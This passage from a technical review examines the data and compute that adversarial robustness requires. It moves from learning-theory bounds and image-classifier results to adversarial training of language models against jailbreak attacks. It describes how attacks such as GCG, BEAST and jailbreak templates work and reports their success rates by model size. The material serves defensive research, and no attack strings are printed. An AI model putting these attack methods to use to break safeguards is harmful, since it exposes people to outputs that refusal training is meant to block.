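The proof removes one example at a time. Suppose that without a certain example, the vote is wrong on some disguise z of it. Then at least half of the classifiers trained without the example are wrong on z, while every classifier trained with it is right. If this happens for q examples, a counting argument shows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce classifiers that are wrong on q/5 or more of these disguises. But any particular pattern of that many mistakes can come only from subsets that leave out every example involved, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do. The class can produce at most about (eq/v)^v patterns,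 which is too few to account for the 1/16 unless q is at most 60v. The average robust error with m training examples is therefore at most about 60v/m.

The size of U(x) never enters, because the proof needs only one disguise for each example on which the vote fails.

The PAC bounds are consistent with the Gaussian lower bound because they describe the hardest distribution, for which even ordinary learning with linear classifiers takes on the order of d examples. The Gaussian classes take far fewer examples to learn without an attacker, so an attacker can greatly increase the number they require without increasing the number required for the hardest distribution.

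The new learners need a lot of computation. A random selection of about v* subsets can replace the full collection, but Montasser proved that some classes need at least v* rounds of robust training, however many examples the learner has. With v = 20, that can mean 2,097,151 rounds, compared with three for ordinary learning.

For a particular class and attack set, the data requirement can be much smaller than these bounds. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the attacker can turn any input into any other. If some classifier has no robust error, every input must have the same label, and one example is enough to learn it. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a dimension that depends on both the class and the attack set and determines which classes are robustly learnable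 and how much data they need. It also gives a learner that is optimal in the worst case over distributions. Montasser's 2026 proof implies that this dimension never exceeds a constant times v.

### Learning only from the attacks someone finds

Red-teaming gives developers only the attacks in U(x) that someone found. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, worked out what a learner can guarantee when it has no description of U(x) and depends on an attacker for examples.

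Their bounds use the Littlestone dimension L, which is defined using a learner that answers one input at a time and sees the correct answer after each. L is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best such learner while keeping the correct answers consistent with some classifier in the class. With 2²⁰ cut-offs on a line, the opponent can keep choosing the middle point and declaring the learner's answer wrong. Each round halves the remaining cut-offs, so L is 20, although the VC dimension is 1. With infinitely many cut-offs, L is infinite.

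The table leaves out constants and the dependence on δ, and assumes that some classifier in the class resists every attack in question.

| What the learner has | Guarantee | Examples | Attack searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect attack oracle | robust error at most ε against all of U(x) | L/ε | L²/ε |
| One fixed, imperfect attacker | error at most ε against that attacker | (L log L)/ε | (L log L)/ε |
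| A live attacker after release | at most L successful attacks in total | none in advance | none |

A perfect attack oracle takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns a successful attack or certifies that none exists. The simplest learner goes through its training examples in order, queries the oracle on each, and updates the classifier whenever the oracle returns an attack. It stops after a complete pass without a successful attack. It makes at most L updates, so it needs at most L + 1 passes. To resist several attack families at once, the learner can query a separate oracle for each.

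For cases where L is much larger than v, Montasser and colleagues offered a different learner. The number of examples it needs depends only on v and v*, but the number of oracle calls could be exponential in v and v*. Montasser's 2026 result makes the number of calls polynomial in v and v*, though still proportional to L.

Against an imperfect attacker, the learner can keep updating until one classifier survives a long run of attacks on fresh examples. Suppose the learner updates after each mistake, makes at most L = 20 mistakes, and should have at most a δ = 5% chance of accepting a classifier that the attacker beats on more than ε = 1% of examples. Such a classifier has less than a 0.25% chance of surviving attacks on 600 examples in a row, so the learner is unlikely to accept one over 20 updates. For a perfect oracle, *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*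 (2020) gives an explicit bound of 2(L/ε) log(L/δ) examples, or about 24,000 here.

The guarantee covers only this attacker, and only if it doesn't change its methods. A stronger attacker may succeed far more often. For refusal training, the fixed attacker could be a red team or an attack program, including one that developers train for the purpose.

The live setting resembles monitoring a released model and updating it after every successful jailbreak. The limit of L successes holds even if the attacker adapts, but the learner must notice each success and learn the correct answer. The limit applies only to the number of successes, not to the damage each one does.

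More ordinary data can't always replace attacks. For cut-offs, the learner needs on the order of L oracle calls even when given D in full, because only attacks can reveal which of many possible attack sets it faces. For classes in general, the proven lower bound is much weaker, on the order of log log L.

### Enough data but too much computation

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four possible reasons why classifiers are so vulnerable to attack: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. They argued against the data explanation and showed that the computation explanation is possible.

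Their argument about data starts with a list of F classifiers, one of which has no robust error. The probability that a classifier with robust error above ε makes no robust mistakes on n random examples is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If n is somewhat above (log F)/ε, every such classifier on the list will probably make at least one robust mistake. Even a list of 2^d classifiers therefore requires only about d/ε examples. But the method may have to check every classifier on the list, and each check requires finding the worst attack on every example.

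To show that computation can be an obstacle, they constructed a task with d coordinates that a simple linear classifier solves when there is no attacker. A number of examples polynomial in d contains enough information to find a classifier that resists large shifts. But any statistical-query learner, meaning one that uses the data only through approximate averages (such as the average of some function of the input and its label), needs exponentially many queries to resist even small shifts. Logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent (the usual way to train neural networks) all fit this description.

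The construction places the robust signal in a few randomly chosen directions of what otherwise looks like Gaussian noise. In those directions the two classes are well separated, but many of their averages match those of the noise. A learner that doesn't already know those directions can hardly detect the signal, and it needs exponentially many queries even if the averages it gets back are exponentially precise.

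The proof doesn't cover methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classification, although Bubeck and his co-authors expected these to fail too. Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction to statistical queries with a standard cryptographic assumption. Its task has a classifier that withstands shifts about as large as the inputs, but no efficient algorithm can learn it if the assumption holds. Both tasks are artificial, so they show that robust learning can be computationally hard, but not whether refusal is one of the hard cases.

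### From classifiers to language models

The best bounds require exact robust training, which isn't possible for a language model because nobody can check all the disguises of even one request. Developers are closer to the case of an imperfect attacker, but the guarantee for that case requires a learner with a known limit on its mistakes, and ordinary neural network training has no known limit. In 2021, Montasser and colleagues pointed out that no theorem guaranteed that adversarial training with one program's attacks would protect a model even from new attacks by the same program.

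The bounds are also too large to use as estimates. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2^(16 billion) classifiers, so its VC dimension is at most 16 billion. With ε = 1%, v/ε could be as high as 1.6 trillion examples. That figure ignores what the model learned before refusal training, which may greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

Another assumption is that the attacker can choose the disguise but not the request, whereas real attackers choose both. A robust error of 1% under D offers little protection if an attacker can find the breakable 1% of requests and send only those. Where the correct answer is disputed, every classifier may have some robust error. If so, the bound depends on 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, which means a hundred times as many examples at ε = 1%.

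Adversarial training of a single network is proper learning, because it produces a network of the chosen design. Montasser and colleagues left open in 2019 whether realistic neural networks can hide errors as their constructed class does. If they can, several separately trained models voting on whether to refuse might do better than one. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether such combinations improve robustness in practice.

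In theory, a vast number of possible disguises doesn't necessarily mean that developers must collect a vast number of distinct harmful requests. But they do need a way to find the disguises that break the current model. The result for cut-offs shows that without one, even unlimited undisguised requests may not be enough.

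## How image classifiers met the extra cost

Researchers have tested this theory on image classifiers for longer than on any other kind of model. Most results below come from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input has 3,072 coordinates. The standard attacker may change each value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is usually too little for a person to notice.

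The usual attack program starts by changing the image at random within the allowed limit. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the model's loss, moves the value a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Adversarial training typically runs 10 such steps on every training image. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

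### The gap in 2018

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues applied adversarial training to a wide residual network, a common design for image classifiers. The network learned to classify nearly all its training images correctly under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 47% under attack and about 87% without one. The network was therefore large enough, and the training procedure good enough, to resist attacks on the 50,000 training images, but this resistance only partly extended to new images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was about 90% on test images and only slightly higher on training images.

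The researchers also trained networks on random subsets of different sizes. On all three datasets, networks needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without one. The clearest case was SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, where standard accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 is too small to show where its curve would flatten.

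These curves measure how much data one training method needed in 2018. Unlike the Gaussian lower bound, they don't show that every method needs that much, and later networks resisted attacks much better with the same 50,000 labelled photographs.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, repeated passes over the same images rarely hurt test accuracy much. But in adversarial training, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, robust error on test images reaches a low point and then rises, even as robust error on the training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. The table gives robust test error on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with an attack limit half as large).

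| Dataset | Lowest during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Each pass through the training data attacks every image afresh, but these additional attacks did not substitute for more images. After 150 passes, the CIFAR-10 network had trained on 150 attacked versions of each photograph, 7.5 million in all, and was less robust than after about 100 passes.

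The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means setting some images aside, testing robust error on them during training, and keeping the copy of the network that does best. With 1,000 images set aside, a smaller network reached a robust error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% of its best copy on the test set. Hiding patches of the images and blending pairs of images, with training run to the end, gave higher errors of 48.8% and 49.1%. With early stopping, the original method of Mądry and colleagues also performed as well as newer methods that had seemed substantially better.

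Larger networks had lower robust error, but they too got worse towards the end of training. More images were the only addition that clearly beat early stopping alone. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images and stopped early, robust error fell to 40.2%.

When data is very scarce, adversarial training can increase error under attack. In an experiment in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), networks learned to classify birds from only 20 images, and the attacker could change the lighting. Error under attack averaged 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training, with early stopping in both cases. With large training sets, adversarial training led to lower error under attack than ordinary training.

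### Why images without labels help

No person had labelled the 500,000 extra images. They could still help because a robust mistake can happen in only two ways: the classifier is wrong on x itself, or its answer changes somewhere in U(x). Therefore

err_U(h) ≤ err(h) + Pr[ h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ].

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) bases its analysis on this split. The first term is ordinary accuracy, which takes only the ordinary amount of labelled data to learn. The second is stability, which compares the classifier's answers with each other without using the correct label y. Stability is useless without accuracy, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. If a classifier has a standard error of 5% and an attacker can change its answer on 30% of inputs, its robust error is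 at most 35%, and unlabelled images can help to reduce the 30%.

In the Gaussian example with 10,000 dimensions, the classifier trained on one labelled example rarely errs on ordinary inputs, so it can almost certainly label three more examples correctly. Averaging all four gives the same weights as four labelled examples would, and robust error falls from 53% to 0.03%.

Zhai and colleagues proved a general version for the Gaussian classes with a slightly different method. The learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled points are most spread out, which is roughly the line between the two class centres. It then uses one labelled point to decide which end is positive. With a number of unlabelled points proportional to d, this method has a robust error of at most 1% for shifts of up to 1/2.

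The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues still applies when some of the data is unlabelled, because an example without its label can't contain more information than the same example with it. The learner still needs as many examples, but most of them can be unlabelled, which makes them cheaper to collect.

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, as did Alayrac, Uesato and colleagues in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Both teams used robust self-training on extra images. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests networks with a fixed set of four attack programs called AutoAttack, their networks have robust accuracies of 59.5% and 56.0% on CIFAR-10. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained without extra images scores 44.0%.

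Those networks differ in more than their data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) provides a cleaner comparison, with two leaderboard entries that use the same network design. The score was 57.1% without extra images and 65.9% with them.

### From collected images to generated ones

Unlabelled photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 are also limited, so in 2021 researchers turned to image generators. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added a million generated images in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) added 100 million in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used 50 million from a newer generator in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. All three studies used the same network design, with 267 million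 parameters.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) increased the number of images to 300 million and used a somewhat larger network. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) returned to Wang and colleagues' 50 million images but used a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model.

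| Work | Generated images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 50 million | 95.8% | 75.0% |

The number of images alone accounts for little of this progress. In 2021, a network trained on 100 million images scored only two points higher than one trained on 1 million, even though it also trained for longer. Wang and colleagues then gained almost five points with 50 million images, because their images looked more like real photographs.

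In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated training images. Robust accuracy, measured with a weaker attack than AutoAttack, was 56.9% with only the original photographs, 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated, and almost the same, 73.6%, when all of them were.

Generated images help even though the generators learned from the same CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifiers. In the Gaussian problem, generated data would not help, because new points drawn from a generator fitted to n examples would repeat the generator's errors about θ. Image generators presumably help because their design builds in something about photographs that classifiers don't learn from 50,000 labelled examples.

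Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is the best result from 2025 or 2026 covered here, but it isn't on the RobustBench leaderboard. As of April 2026, the leaderboard still ranked the 2024 network first, at 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead lists a modified version of that network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but RobustBench reports that an attack tailored to the modification lowers this to 73.10%. The 98 networks that Bunzel took from the leaderboard all date from 2018 to 2024.

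Extra data has also reduced the loss of standard accuracy that comes with robustness. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. But in the table, standard accuracy rises along with robust accuracy, and the last entry's standard accuracy is higher than the 94.8% of the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, which has a robust accuracy of zero. Raghunathan and colleagues had predicted something like this with their constructed problem, where the trade-off came only from a shortage of data.

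### Where scaling stalls

To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the test loss, which combines performance with and without an attack:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E both depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

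The formula also gives the best way to divide computing power between a larger network and more training images. With good images, a tenfold increase in compute should be split about equally, making the network and the dataset each roughly three times as large. For the worst generator, a simpler fit to the training runs gives a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, since more bad images add little. Bartoldson and colleagues used these estimates to train a 79-million-parameter network that reached 71.6%. It beat the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues with no more training compute.

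Their largest run used over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach 73.7% robust accuracy. According to the fitted curve, accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect images. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The exact figure means little because it is extrapolated over almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, but even if it is off by a large factor, that family would still need far more computation than is practical. Wu and colleagues showed that a different design can improve robustness without new images.

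The 90% ceiling seems to come from the attack set. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network, and could not reliably recognise the original class in 727. In some, the attack had left no clear object, and in others it had created a convincing picture of something else. If people got all the remaining test images right, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

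So a limit of 8 per colour value doesn't always keep the right answer fixed, though it was chosen to. The human test was small, and its images were designed to fool a network, not people. Still, it suggests that part of the measured robust error wasn't a failure of learning and that no amount of data would remove it.

### The law of robustness

More data may also require a larger model. A model with about n parameters can usually fit n training labels. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about n × d parameters, where d is again the number of coordinates in an input.

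They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the model's output can change per unit of change in its input. If L is small, a small shift can't change the output much. For a model with p parameters, leaving out constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p).

With p close to n, L is at least about √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The theorem applies when the labels are partly random and the model fits them more closely than the true pattern alone would allow, which means it has memorised some of the noise. A small change in the parameters must change the output only slightly, and the parameters can't be extremely large. The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. High-dimensional Gaussian data has this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures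 of such distributions.

Isoperimetry makes smooth memorisation hard because it means that a smooth function barely varies across the inputs, so it is very unlikely to match the random part of n labels. For a function chosen in advance, the chance is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the bound.

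CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. That lies between the 36 million parameters of a smaller network common on the leaderboard and the 267 million of the larger one. But 154 million is not a threshold, because the theorem leaves constants unspecified and real photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Having enough parameters also doesn't guarantee robustness, since Rice and colleagues' larger networks still overfitted. A model can also resist attacks around most inputs while its output changes sharply elsewhere.

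The law is less relevant to training on generated images. A network trained on each of 300 million images only once or twice need not memorise the noise in their labels, and the bound applies only to networks that do. Bartoldson and colleagues found that networks and datasets should grow at about the same rate, which resembles the law's p ∝ n, but this isn't evidence for the law because language models trained without any attacker show the same pattern.

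### Cheap data and a known attacker

The most useful lesson for refusal training is that much of the extra data doesn't need labels. If two prompts ask for the same thing, a developer can train a model to treat them alike without anyone judging whether the request is harmful. Language models can write such pairs in bulk, much as they write synthetic attack prompts. Some labelled requests are still necessary, because a model that complies with a plain harmful request would learn from these pairs to comply with disguised versions too.

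It is less clear that refusal training would see similar gains, because the networks in the table were trained against essentially the same attacks that the leaderboard uses to test them. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used a more open-ended set of attacks. They tested 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against visible changes such as altered colours, overlaid shapes and artistic styles. Attack success rate here is the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the change.

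Attack success rates were about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and about 13 points lower for models with ten times as many parameters. Larger models also tend to have more training data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, the drop associated with data shrank to about half a point. These models had mostly trained on ordinary images, not attacked ones, so the result doesn't contradict the gains on CIFAR-10. It suggests that large amounts of ordinary data are a poor substitute for training against attacks.

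They then fine-tuned another group of networks on images partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. The training carried over to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to patterns in new colours. For a language model, the equivalent of a new colour would be an attack family missing from its training data.

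## Examples and compute as language models grow

In experiments, larger language models have needed fewer adversarial examples to become robust. But each example takes more compute to find and train on, so the total compute has still gone up. The general bounds of learning theory alone suggest that larger models need more examples, because the bounds grow with VC dimension, which is usually higher for networks with more parameters.

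One model is more sample-efficient than another if it reaches the same attack success rate with fewer examples, and more compute-efficient if it reaches that rate with fewer arithmetic operations. The fullest measurements of both come from Howe and colleagues, whose training loop uses 200 new attacked examples and 1,000 training examples per round.

### Size without adversarial training

Howe and colleagues used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. Pythia is a research family whose models were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models, which are more capable, ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

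To make a classifier, the researchers replaced the part of the model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then fine-tuned the model on 20,000 ordinary examples. The six classification tasks were detecting spam, telling whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations, choosing the more harmless of two, checking whether two passwords match, and picking the longer of two words. In a seventh task, they tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which write text, would still refuse harmful questions under attack. They didn't adversarially train those chat models.

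All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the prompt. The weakest, RandomToken, tries random strings until one works or its budget runs out. BEAST builds a string token by token and keeps the most promising versions. GCG, the strongest, uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, so the attacker needs access to the model's parameters. Attack success rate here is the share of inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

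Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on the word length task. The results for Qwen2.5 classifiers were just as mixed.

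Robustness rose steadily with model size only on the refusal task. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because the chat models had already had safety training, and larger models learn more from the same amount of it. That is hard to check because Qwen2.5's training data isn't public.

### Fewer examples, more compute

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate against the classifiers from above 90% to below 20%. Those rounds produced 1,000 attacked examples, and the model trained on attacked examples 2,800 times and on ordinary ones 2,200 times. Further rounds brought attack success below 5% for models of every size, even though the test attack ran for at least as many steps as any attack used in training. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

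Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given attack success rate, but they didn't improve faster from round to round. Where a large model started out more robust, it kept the same lead. So at least part of the saving in examples comes from that head start, and a larger model without one might need almost as many examples as a smaller model.

The compute bill rises because running a model once takes a number of operations roughly proportional to its parameter count. A model ten times larger would have to reach the target with a tenth of the examples just to break even. Most of this compute probably goes into the search for attacks. GCG tests 128 candidate strings at every step, and by the last round each search ran for 64 steps, which makes 8,192 evaluations of the model for one attacked example. (Many of these are cheaper than a full pass, because the model can reuse its work on the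 unchanged start of the prompt.)

### Protection against other attacks

A developer can't know which attacks a released model will face, so Howe and colleagues tested their models on attacks that differed from those in training.

Training on GCG also protected models of every size against the weaker BEAST attack, roughly in proportion to the protection it gave against GCG itself. The protection also held when GCG ran for twice as many steps as in training. Training on the weaker RandomToken attack lowered GCG's success rate against small Pythia models from above 95% to below 75%, but helped large ones less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit merely from learning that prompts can end in odd strings, and that large models gain little from this.

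Robustness depended on where the attack string appeared. In training, it always came at the end of the text. When the attacker inserted it 90% of the way through instead, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the spam task, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. The result also depended on the task: the smallest Qwen2.5 model was robust to the new position when classifying spam but not when judging which conversation was more harmless. When the string came at the front, no model reliably resisted it, although this attack took so much compute that Howe and colleagues ran it for only one training run per model size.

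The model had learned to resist an attack set U(x) that contains every version of the input with ten tokens added at the end. Adding ten tokens at the front instead gives a different U(x), and robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other, though a person would see the two attacks as nearly the same trick. Larger models did better when the change in the attack was small, but even a model with 11.6 billion parameters had not learned that such strings are irrelevant wherever they appear.

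### Offence against defence

Attackers can spend compute too, and their returns are remarkably regular. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the attacker's compute, the measurements roughly follow

ρ / (1 − ρ) = 10^b · κ^a,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. When ρ is small, the left side is almost equal to ρ, so success grows as a power of compute. With a = 1, for instance, an attacker who doubles the compute turns a 1% success rate into about 2%.

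A small amount of adversarial training shifts this curve substantially. On the spam task, an attack that used one millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute on each input succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used one hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the compute spent on adversarial training, D, against the compute A that an attacker must spend per input to reach a 2% success rate. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line with slope s means

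A ∝ D^s.

If s were 1, doubling D would force the attacker to double A. For every model size plotted, s was below 1. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, multiplying D by 100 would force the attacker to multiply A by only 10. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender against an attack that the model hadn't trained on.

Those results are for a fixed model size. As models grew, the lines moved up and to the left, meaning that less defence compute produced more resistance. If this trend continued, attacking a large enough model would require more compute than defending it. The data don't show how large that model would be, or whether the trend would continue.

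A year earlier, in the 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave reported from the same project that the compute needed for an attack rose in proportion to the compute used for defence, but that defence took orders of magnitude more compute than attack, and that model size hardly changed this balance. The later paper's results are less favourable to the defender on how attack compute grows with defence compute, but more favourable on the effect of model size.

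The plot also compares compute that a defender uses once, for adversarial training, with compute that the attacker in these experiments uses again for every input. If the defence takes 1,000 times as much compute as one attack, attackers as a group will have used the same amount after 1,000 attacks. Since only 2% of attacks succeed at the plotted amount of compute, an attacker who doesn't care which input works needs about 50 attacks for one success. Leading developers can also use far more compute than these experiments did. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its attacker, built to find weaknesses before release, took roughly as much training compute as the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models.

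### How fast the costs change with size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) estimated exponents for these trends by reanalysing the data that Howe and colleagues released. Canale publicly registered the method and the decision rule before looking at any outcome. The main analysis covers the spam task and eight Pythia sizes from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs per size.

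The cost of a run is what it took to bring GCG's success rate to 10% or less, provided that it stayed there at the next test and that accuracy on unaltered inputs stayed within two points of where it began. All 16 runs got there. With N for the number of parameters, the fits are

examples ∝ N^(−0.42), with a 95% interval for the exponent of −0.52 to −0.31,

compute ∝ N^(0.60), with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78.

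A model ten times larger therefore needs about 10^(−0.42) = 0.38 times as many examples and 10^(0.60) = 4 times as much compute. If the smaller model needs 10,000 examples, the larger one needs about 3,800. The intervals run from 3,000 to 4,900 examples and from 2.6 to 6 times the compute. The two exponents are consistent, because if compute per example is proportional to N, the compute exponent should be about 1 − 0.42 = 0.58.

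The compute needed for this defence still grew more slowly than model size. Pythia's pretraining compute is proportional to model size, N, and the defence would add about 0.3% to that compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

Three other tasks gave somewhat lower exponents.

| Task | Compute exponent | 95% interval | Compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
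| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| Password match | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

None of this held when Howe and colleagues trained the models on RandomToken instead of GCG. In the training they ran, GCG's success rate never fell below 15% at any model size or on any of the four tasks, so no run reached the target and there was no exponent to estimate.

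Canale points out a weakness in the data. To spend similar amounts of compute on each model, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest models 60 rounds and the largest only 5, and the training attacks grew from 8 steps to 64 over each model's training. In round five, the attacks had about 13 steps for the smallest model and 64 for the largest. Small models may have needed extra rounds partly because their early attacks were weak. If so, the true saving in examples is smaller than the exponent of −0.42 suggests, and compute rises faster than the exponent of 0.60 suggests. The four smallest sizes did share one recipe, but the compute exponent for those alone is 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether compute rises or falls with model size.

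Extrapolating to much larger models is also risky because the exponent can rise with model size. Suppose that resisting an attack involves fixing two kinds of failure, and that the compute required grows with model size N as N^0.5 for one and as N for the other. If the second accounts for 10% of the compute today, the overall exponent is 0.55. After a thousandfold increase in model size, it accounts for 78%, and the exponent is 0.89. Canale proved that the exponent rises for any sum of this kind, so a fit to small models gives too low an exponent for large ones. The spam data curve slightly in that direction, but not by enough to rule out chance.

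### Chat models of different sizes

Refusal in a chat model differs from these tasks in most ways that could matter. The reanalysis stops at 2.6 billion parameters, far below the size of leading models. A chat model's answers are also harder to score. Most importantly, GCG's strings belong to a single attack family, and the experiments don't measure how many examples a larger model needs to resist a role-play or a request phrased in the past tense.

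Most measurements on chat models compare finished models of different sizes. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 400 harmful requests to twelve models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table shows the share of requests each model answered.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request | Jailbreak template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
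| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |

Larger models did much better within each family, but again this seems to be largely because they failed less even without a template. The templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer (the probability of getting one divided by the probability of not getting one) by 8 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and by 18 for the smallest, and by between 6 and 18 for all twelve models. Factors other than size also matter a lot. Phi-3.5-mini answered fewer than half as many disguised requests as a Llama model of nearly the same size, though some of that lead depends on how the judge scores incoherent answers. Pal also ran the small models in a compressed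 form on a local machine and the large ones through online services, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

The effect of model size also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* found that an attacker using GCG needed 20 times as much compute to break half the requests on a Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters as on one with 0.5 billion. Much of that increase comes from running a model about 15 times larger. With templates, which take little compute, the increase was only 2.8 times, though that total includes a judge whose compute doesn't depend on the target's size. Within ten tries, the templates still broke 94% of requests on the larger model, compared with 99% on the smaller.

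Other comparisons show no consistent trend. Pal's review of earlier work includes a benchmark that showed no link between size and robustness within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. It also includes a family of DeepSeek models on which GCG succeeded more often as size rose, from about 33% to 55%. In a public competition to attack AI agents, GPT-4.5 was not proportionally more robust than GPT-4o despite being about ten times larger, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) reports prompt injection success rates between 53% and 64% on seven open models from 8 to 120 billion parameters, with no pattern by size.

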